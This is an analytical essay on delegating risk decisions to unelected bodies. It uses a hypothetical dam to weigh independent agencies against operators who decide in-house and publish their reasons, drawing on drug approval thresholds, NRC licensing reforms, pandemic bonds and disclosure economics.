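Giandomenico Majone argues in *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems* that an unelected agency can gain legitimacy through procedure. Elected legislators define its purpose and powers, the agency hears the people affected and gives reasons for its decisions, and courts can review those decisions. He limits this defence to policies that make society better off overall, and leaves redistribution to elected politicians.

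Efficiency and redistribution are hard to separate at a dam. If a collapse would do 120 million of damage and the chance of failure is 20%, lowering the water saves the town 24 million in expected damage and costs the farmers 20 million, for a net gain of 4 million. The legislature could solve much of this problem by requiring the town to compensate the farmers, which would still leave the town better off. Without such a rule, the agency's finding redistributes money, whether or not the agency intends it. Majone's procedures let the farmers argue their case but don't give them a vote.

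Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, sets stricter conditions in *Unelected Power* (2018). He would delegate to a strongly independent agency only if the legislature can state a goal whose achievement outsiders can monitor, society's preferences about it are reasonably settled, and politicians would struggle to keep their promises without delegation. The agency should also have tools that are likely to work, and should not have to make major choices about values or about who gains and loses. Tucker wants it to publish the principles by which it will use its discretion. Legislators should be able to oversee the agency, and should decide beforehand what happens in an emergency that its powers do not cover.

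The deficit trigger meets some of Tucker's conditions well. The goal was a number, politicians clearly had trouble keeping their promise, and the Act fixed how to divide the cuts, so the Comptroller General didn't choose who bore them. But Congress's preferences were not settled. It wanted a balanced budget in principle but resisted the cuts needed to achieve one, and it raised the targets within two years. Giving the Comptroller General stronger protection would not have settled those preferences.

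A trigger worded as "unacceptable risk" fails Tucker's conditions because it leaves the agency to make the value judgment about how much risk to accept. The legislature would have to make that judgment itself before delegating, perhaps by setting a maximum chance of failure or saying how many false alarms it would accept to avoid one miss. Legislators often prefer vague words because they can agree on them without settling such questions, so this requirement may rule out delegation in many of the cases where politicians find it most convenient.

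Another option is to separate the estimate from the decision. An independent body would publish its estimate of the chance of failure, with its evidence, and an elected official would decide whether to lower the reservoir and explain the choice in public. Britain sets its long-term limits on greenhouse gas emissions in a similar way. Under the Climate Change Act 2008, an independent committee recommends a level, and a government that proposes a different one must publish its reasons. In the United States, such a body would also be more likely to fall within the possible exception for offices that only investigate and inform.

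The arrangement makes the value judgement visible. A governor who leaves the water high when the estimated risk is 20% has to say that the harvest is worth that risk, and the town's voters can take this into account at the next election. But the arrangement weakens the commitment that made an outside decider attractive, because an owner who expects the governor to wait has little reason to repair the drains. It is also slow when a wall is deteriorating by the hour. Whether a duty to give reasons leads to better decisions is a separate empirical question.

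These replies answer the general complaint that voters did not choose the decider. Voters can choose the legislators who write the trigger, set its threshold and define the decider's powers, and an engineer who applies the legislators' threshold takes little power from voters. The objection remains strong against an independent body that decides for itself how much risk one group must bear for another's benefit. It is stronger still if elected politicians cannot realistically change the rule after seeing how the body applies it, as with a central bank that only a treaty amendment can change.

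At the dam, the licensing office could hold a public debate about how to weigh the harvest against the houses, then replace "if the wall is failing" with a specific chance of failure. That would answer most of the objection. Engineers can seldom estimate that chance to within a few percentage points, so the estimator would keep some discretion over close cases. Requiring the estimator to publish the range of plausible estimates would at least let the farmers see how close their case was.

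## The objection that approval bodies are too cautious

Farmers who lose a harvest to a false alarm know what happened and whom to blame, but other people harmed by excessive caution are often much harder to identify. If a regulator refuses a drug that would have worked, some patients die of their disease, and nobody can tell which of them the drug would have saved. If it approves a drug that destroys patients' livers, their families can name the drug and ask who approved it.

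For a drug regulator, the trigger is a company's failure to show that its drug is safe and effective, and the required action is to keep the drug off the market. Approving a bad drug is a miss, and refusing a good one is a false alarm. A regulator that wants to avoid blame has a reason to fear misses more than false alarms.

### A threshold shaped by blame

Suppose the dam agency expects the public to blame it for the whole $100 million cost of a miss, but feels only a tenth of the $20 million cost of a false alarm. Its threshold for lowering the reservoir is then

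2 / (2 + 100) = 2.0%,

instead of 16.7%. At a 10% chance of failure, the agency lowers the water at an expected cost of 18 million, although waiting would have cost only 10 million. Close to its threshold, it is willing to drain about 50 sound reservoirs for every failing one. That costs $1 billion and avoids a loss of $100 million.

A mistaken approval is also easier to discover than a mistaken refusal. Once a bad drug is on the market, doctors prescribe it and evidence against it builds up. After a refusal, the company often stops testing the drug, so evidence that the refusal was a mistake may never appear.

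Excessive caution may show up as delay rather than as refusals. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, point out that critics of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from the 1970s to the 1990s complained mainly about how long it took to approve drugs. An agency can always ask for another study, and patients can die waiting for the results even if the agency never refuses the drug.

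### What the 1962 drug law cost

In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that a new drug worked before they could sell it. Until then they only had to show that it was safe. Congress acted after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. The FDA had kept thalidomide off the American market under the older law.

Companies introduced about 42 entirely new chemical drugs a year between 1951 and 1962, and about 16 a year between 1963 and 1970. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman (1973) used what buyers pay for drugs and experts' ratings of them to estimate what patients lost as a result. He concluded that patients lost far more in benefits from effective drugs than they saved on useless ones, and that the net effect was like a 5–10% tax on drug purchases.

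According to a sympathetic summary in Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), he also found that the law did not reduce the share of ineffective drugs. This may be the more damaging result, because it would mean the law kept out effective and ineffective drugs at about the same rate.

The fall in new drugs could have other causes, such as a shortage of easy discoveries. A better test would compare the United States with a country like Britain, where companies worked with much the same science under different rules. Eight years of data are also little help in estimating the value of preventing a rare disaster like thalidomide. And Congress made the trigger stricter, so even if Peltzman is right, his result doesn't show that the FDA applied it too cautiously.

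### The right error rate for each disease

*Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) calculates how strict the FDA should be for 25 of the most lethal diseases. In a typical trial, one group of patients takes the new drug and another takes a placebo or the existing treatment. The regulator approves the drug if the first group does sufficiently better. By convention, the cut-off gives an ineffective drug a 2.5% chance of passing. A looser cut-off would let through more drugs that work, but also more that don't.

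Let α be the chance that a useless drug passes, and β the chance that an effective one fails. The model assumes that the drug is equally likely to be useless or effective. If N patients have the disease, the expected harm after the trial is

N × (c₁α + c₂β) / 2,

where c₁ is the harm per patient from approving a useless drug with side effects, and c₂ is the harm per patient from refusing an effective one. The model adds the harm done during the trial, both to participants who take a useless drug and to everyone who waits longer because a larger trial takes more time. It then finds the trial size and cut-off that minimise the total.

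In an earlier version of the paper, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) explain how they calculate the costs. To get c₂, they add a disease's deaths to its years lived with disability (years of illness weighted by severity), then divide the sum by the number of people who have the disease or died of it. c₂ is 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer. They apply the same formula to the side effects of medical treatment to get a c₁ of 0.07, which they use for every drug.

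For a trial of a given size, minimising the harm means approving the drug when the probability that it works exceeds c₁ / (c₁ + c₂). This is the dam formula with different costs. The table applies it to six diseases from the 2015 version.

| Disease | Severity (c₂) | Approve if the chance that the drug works exceeds | Best rate of passing useless drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 9% | 27.9% |
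| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 13% | 16.6% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 21% | 8.1% |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 37% | 3.3% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 58% | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 58% | 1.2% |

The usual 2.5% is far too strict for pancreatic cancer, where the 2019 version puts the best rate at 23.9% to 27.8%, and too lenient for prostate cancer, where it puts the best rate at 1.2% to 1.5%. In the 2015 version, 2.5% is too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases, but these are leading causes of death, so the list leaves out the milder illnesses for which 2.5% would be too lenient.

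Fear of blame should make a regulator too strict about every disease, so it doesn't explain this pattern well. A better explanation is that regulators apply the usual error rates by convention, whatever the disease. Montazerhodjat and Lo note that these rates came to medicine from manufacturing.

The figure for pancreatic cancer depends heavily on the assumption that half of the drugs in trials work. If only one in ten did, the best error rate for a trial of the same size would fall from 27.9% to about 8.5%. If a regulator still used the 27.9% rate, about seven in ten of the drugs it approved would do nothing for the disease. But 8.5% is still more than three times the usual rate, so there is still a case, though a weaker one, for being more lenient with drugs for the deadliest diseases.

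### Safety problems after a deadline

A 1992 law let the FDA charge drug companies fees in return for promising to review their applications faster. By 2008 the agency's goal was to decide on 90% of new drugs within ten months, or six months for priority drugs. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that the average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

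Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn (2008) examined whether this speed led to more safety problems. They found that the FDA later withdrew, or added its most serious safety warning to, 14% of the drugs it had approved shortly before a deadline and 3% of other drugs. After the FDA pointed out mistakes in the data, Carpenter published corrected figures of 15% of 88 near-deadline drugs and 5% of 226 others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

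That is only about 13 drugs against 11, so reclassifying a few could change the result considerably. Carpenter and colleagues found the same pattern in a 2012 study covering more years. They suggest that deadlines cut short the last stage of a review, when officials discuss a drug's risks and how to warn doctors about them. But in *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli found no robust or statistically significant link after correcting errors in the data and adding factors the study had left out. Nardinelli was an FDA economist and had already defended the agency in 2008. That doesn't make his objections wrong, but it is a reason to want an outside replication.

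If Carpenter is right, the FDA used some of the time that critics regard as delay to find real dangers. But the deadlines also got useful drugs to patients sooner, and Carpenter and colleagues accept that this benefit could outweigh the harm. A study that counts only safety problems overlooks that benefit, as does a regulator that worries only about safety.

### The costs of not building a reactor

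Critics of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, argue that it counts the risks of building a reactor but not the risks of not building it. A meltdown would end careers at the NRC. If a company gives up on a reactor, a coal or gas plant may run for longer, but nobody traces the resulting illness or emissions back to the NRC.

Congress responded with the ADVANCE Act of 2024, which required the NRC to change its mission statement so that regulation would be efficient and not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear energy. The act also reduced licensing fees and offered prizes for new technology (Broadband Breakfast, *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Overhauls Licensing Framework*, 2026).

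President Trump went further in May 2025 with Executive Order 14300. POWER's *How Trump’s EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026) reports that the order gave the NRC 18 months to decide on a new reactor, 12 months to decide whether an existing one could keep running, and 18 months to rewrite its regulations. The order also required the NRC to consider economic and national security benefits alongside safety.

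As evidence of regulatory failure, the order said that the government had authorised 133 civilian reactors between 1954 and 1978, but that only two of those authorised since had entered commercial operation. It also blamed the NRC's hourly fees, which could reward slow reviews even if officials did not fear blame.

The number of reactors is weak evidence, because companies had other reasons not to build. NBC Los Angeles' *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment* describes how cheap natural gas helped close a dozen reactors. The NRC also licensed two reactors at Turkey Point in Florida in 2018 that the owner has never built. The recent increase in review speed is more informative. POWER reports that the NRC renewed the licence of the Robinson plant in less than 12 months, its fastest review of that kind. Either the earlier reviews contained a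 lot of unnecessary work or the new ones leave out something necessary, and it will take years of operation to find out which.

By late November 2026 the NRC had finished several of the new rules:

- Campbell (2026), in *Navigating Nuclear*, describes a new licensing route, adopted in March, that relies more on estimates of how likely accidents are and how much harm they would do.
- In October the NRC allowed applicants to reuse test data from reactors built under energy and defence department programmes, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*.
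- Hearings in which opponents challenge a licence now have limits of 18, 12 or 6 months, depending on their complexity. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) says the limits apply to proceedings announced from 3 December.
- The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that the NRC's committee of outside safety experts will lose its regular reviews of licence renewals and of safety research. The change takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections.

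The most disputed change was still a proposal in September. For about 50 years the NRC has required companies to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even when they are already below the legal limit. In July 2026 it proposed replacing this principle with fixed dose thresholds. A letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) asks the NRC to justify the change and to account for the combined effect of 27 new sets of rules. The word "reasonably" already allows for cost, but someone has to judge what is reasonable. Fixed thresholds would leave less room for that judgment, and so for excessive caution, but companies would no longer have to reduce doses below the thresholds when doing so is cheap.

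Former regulators are more worried about political pressure. In *Trump has undermined the agency* (Nilsen, 2026), former NRC chair Allison Macfarlane said that political influence over a nuclear regulator puts the whole country at risk, citing the collusion between government and industry that preceded the Fukushima disaster. Nilsen also saw an internal proposal to cut annual inspection hours by 40%, although officials said the inspectors stationed at each plant would stay. An NRC employee told her that inspectors had found significant problems that plants had missed. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the agency had lost its most experienced people. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a research and campaign group, was among the sceptics of the rule on reusing test data.

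Ho Nieh, the current chair of the NRC, denies that the agency has lost its independence by moving faster, and told a conference in June that "independence does not mean isolation" (Acharya 2026). The NRC also says that applicants who reuse test data must meet the same safety standards.

These reforms make two separate changes. Telling the NRC to count the benefits of a reactor could correct a distorted threshold. Cutting inspections and outside reviews gives the NRC less information about the risk, which leads to more mistakes wherever the threshold is set. The NRC expects the smaller role for its expert committee to save roughly $390,000 a year, so even a very small increase in the chance of a serious accident would outweigh the saving.

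### When politicians were more cautious

The American evidence can't show that independence causes excessive caution. The President can dismiss the head of the FDA at any time, so the FDA is not an independent body in the sense used here. Peltzman, moreover, was criticizing a law that elected politicians had passed. A better comparison would have independent bodies and elected politicians answer the same question at the same time.

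Europe came close to such a comparison in March 2021, after reports of unusual blood clots in people who had received AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccine. Denmark suspended the vaccine on 11 March, and Germany, France, Italy and Spain did so on 15 March. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) maintained that the benefits outweighed the risks, and confirmed this on 18 March after a review. Germany, France and Italy resumed vaccination the next day. The head of Italy's medicines agency said the Italian suspension had been a political choice, made after other countries had stopped.

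Experts also had a part in the suspensions. Germany's health minister said he was following the advice of the federal vaccine institute, and in Denmark the health authority made the decision. The suspensions also responded to a real danger. On 7 April the EMA listed the clots as a very rare side effect, after reviewing 86 cases, 18 of them fatal, among about 25 million vaccinated people. That is fewer than one death per million, but several countries went on to restrict the vaccine to older people, who had more to gain from it. Pausing the vaccine only for younger people would have left fewer people at high risk from Covid-19 waiting for a dose.

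YouGov polls taken before and after the suspensions show that, between late February and mid-March, the share of people who considered the vaccine safe fell from 59% to 38% in Spain and from 54% to 36% in Italy. By then 55% of Germans and 61% of French people considered it unsafe, although confidence in the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines hardly changed. In Britain, which never suspended the vaccine, 77% still thought it was safe. The polls can't separate the effect of the suspensions from that of the clots, which the press would have reported anyway. But if the suspensions were meant to reassure people, they clearly did not succeed.

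Politicians can fear visible victims at least as much as officials do. People will blame a health minister who urged vaccination for a fatal clot, but they will blame the virus for a death while vaccination is paused. Continuing to vaccinate also looks more reckless once neighbouring countries have stopped. The EMA's job was to weigh benefits against risks, and it did not run the vaccination campaigns or face an election.

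Job security should reduce the blame officials bear for both kinds of error, so it need not change the threshold. Independence makes excessive caution worse only if it protects officials from complaints about delay more than from complaints about accidents. This could happen at an agency whose officials meet accident victims at public hearings but never meet waiting patients.

### Making delay count

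A deadline gives waiting patients something definite to complain about, because anyone can see when an agency misses it. But it puts the same pressure on a review that has found a worrying signal as on one that has found nothing. Letting the agency extend a deadline once, if it publishes what it still needs to find out, would keep most of the pressure and avoid some rushed decisions.

The law could also require an agency to state the costs it uses. In the dam example, an agency that acts at 2% would have to say either that a lost harvest costs only $2 million or that a flood costs $1 billion, and the farmers could challenge either figure. An instruction only to consider benefits, like the one in the executive order, is weaker because it lets the agency choose the weights, under pressure from a President who can now probably dismiss its members.

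Conditional approval reduces the harm from a wrong decision. The regulator lets some patients have a promising drug while the company collects more evidence, and withdraws the drug if it fails. Suppose this halved the harm from approving a useless drug for prostate cancer. The regulator could then approve a drug with at least a 41% chance of working, instead of 58%, according to the formula behind the table.

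This works only if the regulator acts on the later evidence. AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act* describes a review of 560 drugs. The review found that the stronger powers the FDA gained in 2007 did not change the overall time before it first acted on a drug's safety, although some actions came sooner. Withdrawing a drug also creates its own visible victims. Before the FDA withdrew its conditional approval of Avastin for breast cancer in 2011, women who believed the drug was keeping them alive pleaded with the agency not to.

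### How to tell whether a body is too cautious

A low number of disasters doesn't show that an agency is too cautious, because a well-judged agency would also have few. A high share of false alarms doesn't show it either, because at a threshold of 16.7%, most of the reservoirs that a perfect agency only just decides to lower will have sound walls.

Those borderline cases are the ones to study, because a few obviously crumbling walls could make an overcautious agency look accurate on average. If the agency has the right threshold, about one in six of the walls on which it only just decided to act should turn out to be failing. With a threshold of 2%, it would be one in 51. Among 60 such dams, the right threshold would give ten failing walls and the 2% threshold about one, a difference large enough to notice.

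This test would require the agency to record its estimate of the risk before each decision and publish what it later found. This is fairly easy at a dam, because engineers can inspect the wall once the water is down.

A drug regulator would need to follow the drugs it narrowly refused, through later trials or use in countries that approved them. By the figures in the table, it should refuse a pancreatic cancer drug only if the drug has less than a 9% chance of working. If 30% of the pancreatic cancer drugs it narrowly refused later proved effective, its standard would be much too strict. The NRC could publish how often the last months of a review led to a change in a reactor's design. If they almost never did, it could shorten its reviews at little risk.

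Such records would still leave out companies that never applied because they expected a refusal or a long delay. To estimate that loss, researchers would have to compare countries or periods with different rules, as Peltzman tried to do, and would have the same difficulty ruling out other causes.

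## The case for deciding in-house and publishing the reasons

An agency that records its estimate before each decision and publishes what it later finds lets outsiders judge whether its threshold is right. A dam owner could do the same, and it already has the gauges, the drawings and the technicians who walk along the crest every week. If publishing the record is enough to keep the owner honest, the town below the dam seems to gain little from having an independent body decide instead.

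The case for deciding in-house assumes that the people who run a system know things about it that outsiders never learn, and that having to publish their findings and reasons stops them from abusing that advantage.

### What the operator knows

An independent body usually arrives late. Seepage that a technician saw turn cloudy in March may have cleared by the time an inspector visits in June. The inspector mostly sees what the owner put in its report, and even an honest engineer leaves out a lot when she summarises a year in ten pages. If the inspector also needs the owner's engineers to explain the readings, the town is paying an independent agency to repeat the owner's opinion.

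Moving the decision outside can also make the owner less forthcoming. The owner loses money by telling the agency its estimate whenever that estimate lies between the agency's threshold of 16.7% and the owner's threshold of 66.7%. These are the only cases in which the agency's decision would differ from the owner's. An engineer who knows that a written suspicion could lead to the reservoir being emptied may not write it down, and then her own managers may not hear of it either.

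Good information also makes a biased threshold less harmful. An owner that knew for certain whether its wall was failing would make the right choice at any threshold below 100%. Suppose that nine of the ten dams in the earlier example still have a 2% chance of failing, but the tenth has a 90% chance instead of 60%. The tenth dam's owner now lowers the water, at an expected cost of error of 2 million. An agency that knows only the average risk, 10.8%, leaves all ten reservoirs full, and the expected cost at the tenth dam alone is 90 million. The argument from knowledge is therefore strongest when people on site can clearly see a danger that nobody else can. It is much weaker when they have only a strong suspicion, because at 60% the owner, like the agency, left the reservoir full.

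Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, measured how much local knowledge helped the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India. They doubled the inspection rate at one group of industrial plants and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. These plants complied only slightly better than before. The random visits also found fewer extreme violators than visits to plants that officials had picked themselves.

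The experiment changed both the number of visits and how they were chosen, so the researchers built a model to separate the two effects. In the model, officials receive a rough signal of how much each plant pollutes and use their inspections to reduce pollution as much as they can. The results suggest officials targeted their visits aggressively. Half of the plants received less than one inspection a year, while the plants that officials expected to be dirtiest could receive ten. In simulations, inspections that the regulator assigned reduced pollution three times more than the same number of random ones.

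The threefold figure depends on the assumption that officials were trying to cut pollution and not, for example, sparing their friends. The officials worked for the regulator, so to the plants they were outsiders. The study therefore supports giving discretion to someone who knows the area, but it doesn't show that a polluter should judge itself. An advocate of self-determination would point to the study's finding that the regulator still had poor information about pollution. The plants were better placed to know what they emitted, but they might not have reported it truthfully. The same researchers had studied that problem in a 2013 experiment on the plants' auditors.

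### Narrow criteria and the pandemic bonds

Legislators and courts often restrict what an unelected decider may consider, as the European Court of Justice did in *Meroni*. This helps to answer the complaint that nobody voted for the decider, but a decider that may only apply written criteria has to find that the trigger has not fired whenever a danger takes a form the criteria don't cover.

The World Bank's pandemic bonds had this problem. After the 2014 Ebola crisis in West Africa, when the world was slow to raise money, the bank set up a fund called the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility to help the poorest countries respond to large outbreaks. In 2017 it bought insurance for the fund by selling bonds to investors and making similar contracts, called swaps, with insurance companies. Investors would lose some or all of their money if an outbreak met certain conditions. The World Bank's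 *Fact Sheet* (2020) gives the conditions for a coronavirus:

- At least 12 weeks had passed since the outbreak began.
- There were at least 250 cases, and at least 250 deaths in the low- and middle-income countries where the bank lends.
- At least two countries had 20 or more deaths each.
- Confirmed cases made up more than 20% of all cases.
- The number of cases in the countries where the bank lends was growing exponentially.

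A risk-modelling company, AIR Worldwide, acted as "calculation agent". It compared World Health Organization (WHO) figures with the conditions and reported whether the outbreak met them. To test for growth in a given week, it also needed the following week's data, and it reported three days after that.

Devex's *A 'hunger pandemic,' ODA levels in flux* reports that the growth condition was the last to be met. Covid-19 first met it on 31 March 2020, and AIR announced this on 17 April. On 27 April the fund's steering body allocated $195.84 million, the maximum for a coronavirus, to 64 countries. The countries had received all of the money by 30 September. According to ProgramBusiness' *Pandemic Insurance for Poor Countries Pays Out $195.8 Million* (2020), bondholders lost $132.5 million of the $320 million they invested.

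Euromoney's *Poorest countries finally set to get World Bank pandemic bond funds* describes a four-month wait from 31 December. Most of the delay came from the payout conditions. The 12-week rule alone prevented any payment before 24 March, whereas AIR took 17 days to announce that the last condition had been met, largely because the growth test needed a second week of data. A better calculation agent applying the same terms could hardly have been much faster.

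The bonds paid nothing for the Ebola outbreak of 2018 to 2020 in the Democratic Republic of Congo. The fund had formally begun monitoring it, but the insurance was for outbreaks that spread across borders, and this one killed almost nobody outside Congo. The fund also had a separate pot of cash with no mechanical trigger, and it released $50 million of this in 2019 at the Congolese government's request. Only Australia, Germany and Japan, all donors to the fund, had votes on its steering body. So donors using their own judgement acted when the written trigger did not fire.

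This comparison makes the donors look better than it should, because they had already given the money away and presumably wanted to see it used, whereas a dam owner does not want to lose its water. Investors would also have been reluctant to buy a bond that the donors could trigger at will, so narrow criteria were probably necessary to attract private money.

The World Bank defends the bonds as insurance against a worst case, with triggers it chose from historical data in close coordination with the WHO. It points out that donors paid $107.2 million in premiums and that the insurance paid out far more. It also says that the poorest countries had only 4,653 cases, or 0.62% of the world's reported total, when the trigger fired. Insurance against rare disasters should not pay for common ones, but the 0.62% is less reassuring, because countries that can't afford many tests report few cases. The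 payout exceeded the premiums because a pandemic began within three years, and that doesn't show that the money came at a useful time. The bank did not renew the insurance when it expired in July 2020.

A decision-maker with discretion could have paid in February, but it could also have paid for an outbreak that was about to die out. The bonds are a good argument for discretion where nobody can foresee what form a danger will take, but a weaker argument for giving that discretion to the party that has to pay.

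### Why silence gives a firm away

An owner that wants to keep its water could announce that the wall is sound and say no more. Two papers from 1981, Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, explain why this may not work. Buyers who know a seller has information will assume that whatever the seller withholds is unfavourable.

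Suppose three dam owners buy insurance against a collapse that would do $100 million of damage. One dam has a 2% chance of failing, one 10% and one 30%, but the insurer doesn't know which is which. It charges each owner the expected damage, so if nobody publishes anything, everyone pays for the average risk of 14%.

| Owner | Chance of failure | Premium if nobody publishes ($ million) | Premium after A publishes ($ million) | Premium after B publishes too ($ million) |
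|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 14 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 10% | 14 | 20 | 10 |
| C | 30% | 14 | 20 | 30 |

Owner A saves 12 million by publishing its survey. The insurer then knows that B and C have the two worse walls, so it charges each of them for an average risk of 20%. This gives B a reason to publish, and once B does, everyone knows C's risk whether C publishes or not. Economists call this process unravelling. It needs no law, because each owner acts only to avoid being mistaken for a worse risk.

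For a trigger, this means that readers should be suspicious when an owner says only that its wall is not failing. An owner whose wall is well clear of danger can remove that suspicion by publishing its readings and its estimate. This lets a careful owner whose assurances nobody believed become credible without giving up the decision.

### Making an admission the cheaper choice

Unravelling exposes owner C, but it doesn't make C lower its reservoir. C may prefer to pay the higher premium if it costs less than the lost water. To get a firm to admit that a trigger has fired and act on it, there must be a penalty for pretending that it hasn't.

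Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, work out how large the penalty has to be. Let q be the chance that the authorities examine someone who has reported nothing, s the penalty if they find a violation, and r the charge for someone who reports the violation voluntarily. Staying silent costs q × s on average, so a violator reports if

r ≤ q × s.

If the penalty is $50 million and the chance of an examination is 20%, a violator who stays silent pays $10 million on average. Charging $10 million to those who confess will then bring violators forward. It won't encourage more violations, because a violation still costs $10 million on average. The authorities also save money, since they no longer have to examine anyone who has confessed.

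Admitting that the trigger has fired costs the dam owner $20 million in lost water. Leaving aside its own losses in a collapse, the owner will admit it only if being caught in a lie would cost at least $20 million/q, where q is the chance that the authorities check a silent owner. That is $200 million if the chance is 10%, and $80 million if it is 25%. Kaplow and Shavell's authorities can also encourage honesty by lowering r, the penalty for those who report themselves, but nobody can reduce the loss from the water. The state could pay part of that cost instead. If it paid half, the penalty needed with a 10% chance of a check would fall to $100 million.

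In Kaplow and Shavell's model, the optimal probability of an examination is always above zero, because nobody would have a reason to confess if there were no chance of one. Owners who make their own findings therefore still need an outside inspector, but she checks some of those findings instead of making them all herself. When Kaplow and Shavell extend the model to several kinds of violation, the authorities should most often check people who claim to have done nothing wrong, which for dams means owners who report that the wall is sound. The Gujarat study suggests letting the inspector use her own judgement about which of these owners to visit.

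### When readers can rely on the owner's finding

Publication disciplines an owner only if outsiders can check its findings and punish it for bad ones. False statements must carry a penalty that the owner takes seriously. Any harm must show early enough for someone to reverse it, and the owner must publish its findings whether or not it finds a problem.

Unravelling assumes that an owner can stay silent but can't publish a false number. Gauge readings come close to meeting this assumption because another engineer can read the same gauge, but a statement that the wall "shows no signs of concern" can't be checked that way. The owner may also have reason to withhold some evidence because it is a trade secret or would be useful to a saboteur. If the technicians' knowledge is too subtle to pass on to an inspector, it is also too subtle to publish, so the best reason for letting the owner decide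 is also a reason to doubt that readers can check the result. Publishing a record of estimates and later findings partly solves this problem, since readers can check the record without following the owner's reasoning.

The insurer in the example can respond to a bad wall by raising the premium. People who live below the dam can't switch to another dam, and the customers who buy its electricity may live 200 miles away and have no reason to read a seepage report. Even people with a lot to lose may leave the reading to others. Only field evidence can settle whether real customers and neighbours react to what firms publish.

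A penalty can't exceed what the owner has. If the owner is worth $80 million and the authorities check one silent owner in ten, the expected penalty is at most $8 million, far less than the water is worth. If the checks miss half of the faults, it falls to at most $4 million. Kaplow and Shavell suggest adding the threat of prison, which costs society little if it deters everyone. But an owner may sincerely think that a wall with a 60% chance of failing is not "failing", so a prosecutor would struggle to prove that an owner who said this was lying. Severe penalties can also fall on innocent owners. If every violator confesses, as in the model, the only owners whom the authorities punish for false reports are innocent ones whose examination went wrong. Owners who fear this may drain sound reservoirs to be safe.

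Publication works best when a mistake causes minor harm before it causes serious harm. Kaplow and Shavell mention a toxic spill, where an early report makes it easier to limit the effects. When a leak spreads, neighbours can compare the owner's announcement with what they see and demand a correction. A wall that collapses overnight leaves no time for this, and the collapse may also bankrupt the owner before it pays any penalty. Because collapses are rare, the town also learns very little from ten years without one about whether the owner is careful. An owner that runs a 0.5% risk of collapse each year has a 95% chance of getting through ten years without one, and a careless owner with a 2% annual risk still has an 82% chance.

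Finally, unravelling fails if readers can't tell whether a silent owner is hiding anything. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose tests are sometimes inconclusive. If the seller learns that its product is bad, it says nothing, and buyers can't tell whether it is hiding a bad result or had an inconclusive one.

The same thing could happen with the three dams. Suppose each survey has an even chance of being inconclusive, which leaves the owner knowing only the 14% average. A and B publish whenever they get a clear result, but C keeps quiet. Of every four silent owners, three on average have an inconclusive survey and one is hiding a 30% risk, so the insurer puts the risk behind silence at

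(3 × 14 + 30) / 4 = 18%.

C now pays 18 million instead of 30 million. Honest owners with inconclusive surveys pay 4 million more than they should.

A duty to publish every survey, whatever it found, would keep C from being hidden among them. The duty would have to cover each finding that the trigger has not fired, because any missed trigger would be among those findings. An owner could still avoid bad news by skipping a survey, so the permit would also have to set survey dates and require the owner to report any it missed.

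## Do independent agencies decide better?

The arguments for an outside agency and for an owner who publishes its reasons have both relied heavily on hypothetical dams. Governments have been creating independent agencies for decades, so we should be able to check whether they do better work than less independent ones. The results mostly favour independence, but the effects are uneven, and the evidence comes almost entirely from competition law, banking and inflation.

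### Why it is hard to tell

Suppose a country sells its state telephone company, opens the market to competitors and creates an independent telecoms regulator, all within a year or so. If prices then fall by 30%, the regulator may have caused all of the fall or none of it. Many European countries reformed their markets in roughly this way. Christel Koop and Chris Hanretty's *Political Independence, Accountability, and the Quality of Regulatory Decision-Making* points out that countries had an open market but no regulator in very few years. Any estimate of the regulator's effect depends heavily on those years.

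Governments choose when to grant independence, which makes its effect hard to isolate. A country may make its bank supervisor more independent just after a crisis, when bad loans would have fallen anyway. Success is also hard to define. Gilardi and Maggetti note that regulators have vaguer goals than central banks, and that producers and consumers may disagree about what good regulation is.

Most researchers also measure independence by scoring statutes, because statutes are easy to compare across countries. But agencies can be less free in practice than they are on paper, so these scores can overstate their independence.

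### From the statute to the office

Hanretty and Koop tested this on 87 agencies in 17 Western European countries, using the careers of 321 chief executives. An agency scored low on actual independence if its heads left quickly or often left within six months of a change of government. After the Greek election of 2004, for example, the new government replaced the whole board of the financial markets regulator.

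The correlation between formal and actual independence was only 0.03. A link appeared after controlling for each country's respect for the rule of law and the number of political actors who can block a decision. An increase of one standard deviation in formal independence was then associated with an increase of about 0.2 in actual independence, which had a standard deviation of 0.8 across agencies. An increase of one standard deviation in the rule of law, about the gap between Spain and Britain, had roughly twice the effect. To become as independent in practice as its German counterpart, the Greek regulator would have needed one of the strongest statutes in the sample and rule of law as strong as Norway's.

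Job tenure is an imperfect measure of independence, because a head who always obeys the minister may also stay for years. Hanretty and Koop looked at the longest-serving heads and found no sign of this. But when they counted departures within nine or twelve months of a change of government instead of six, the statute's effect was no longer statistically significant.

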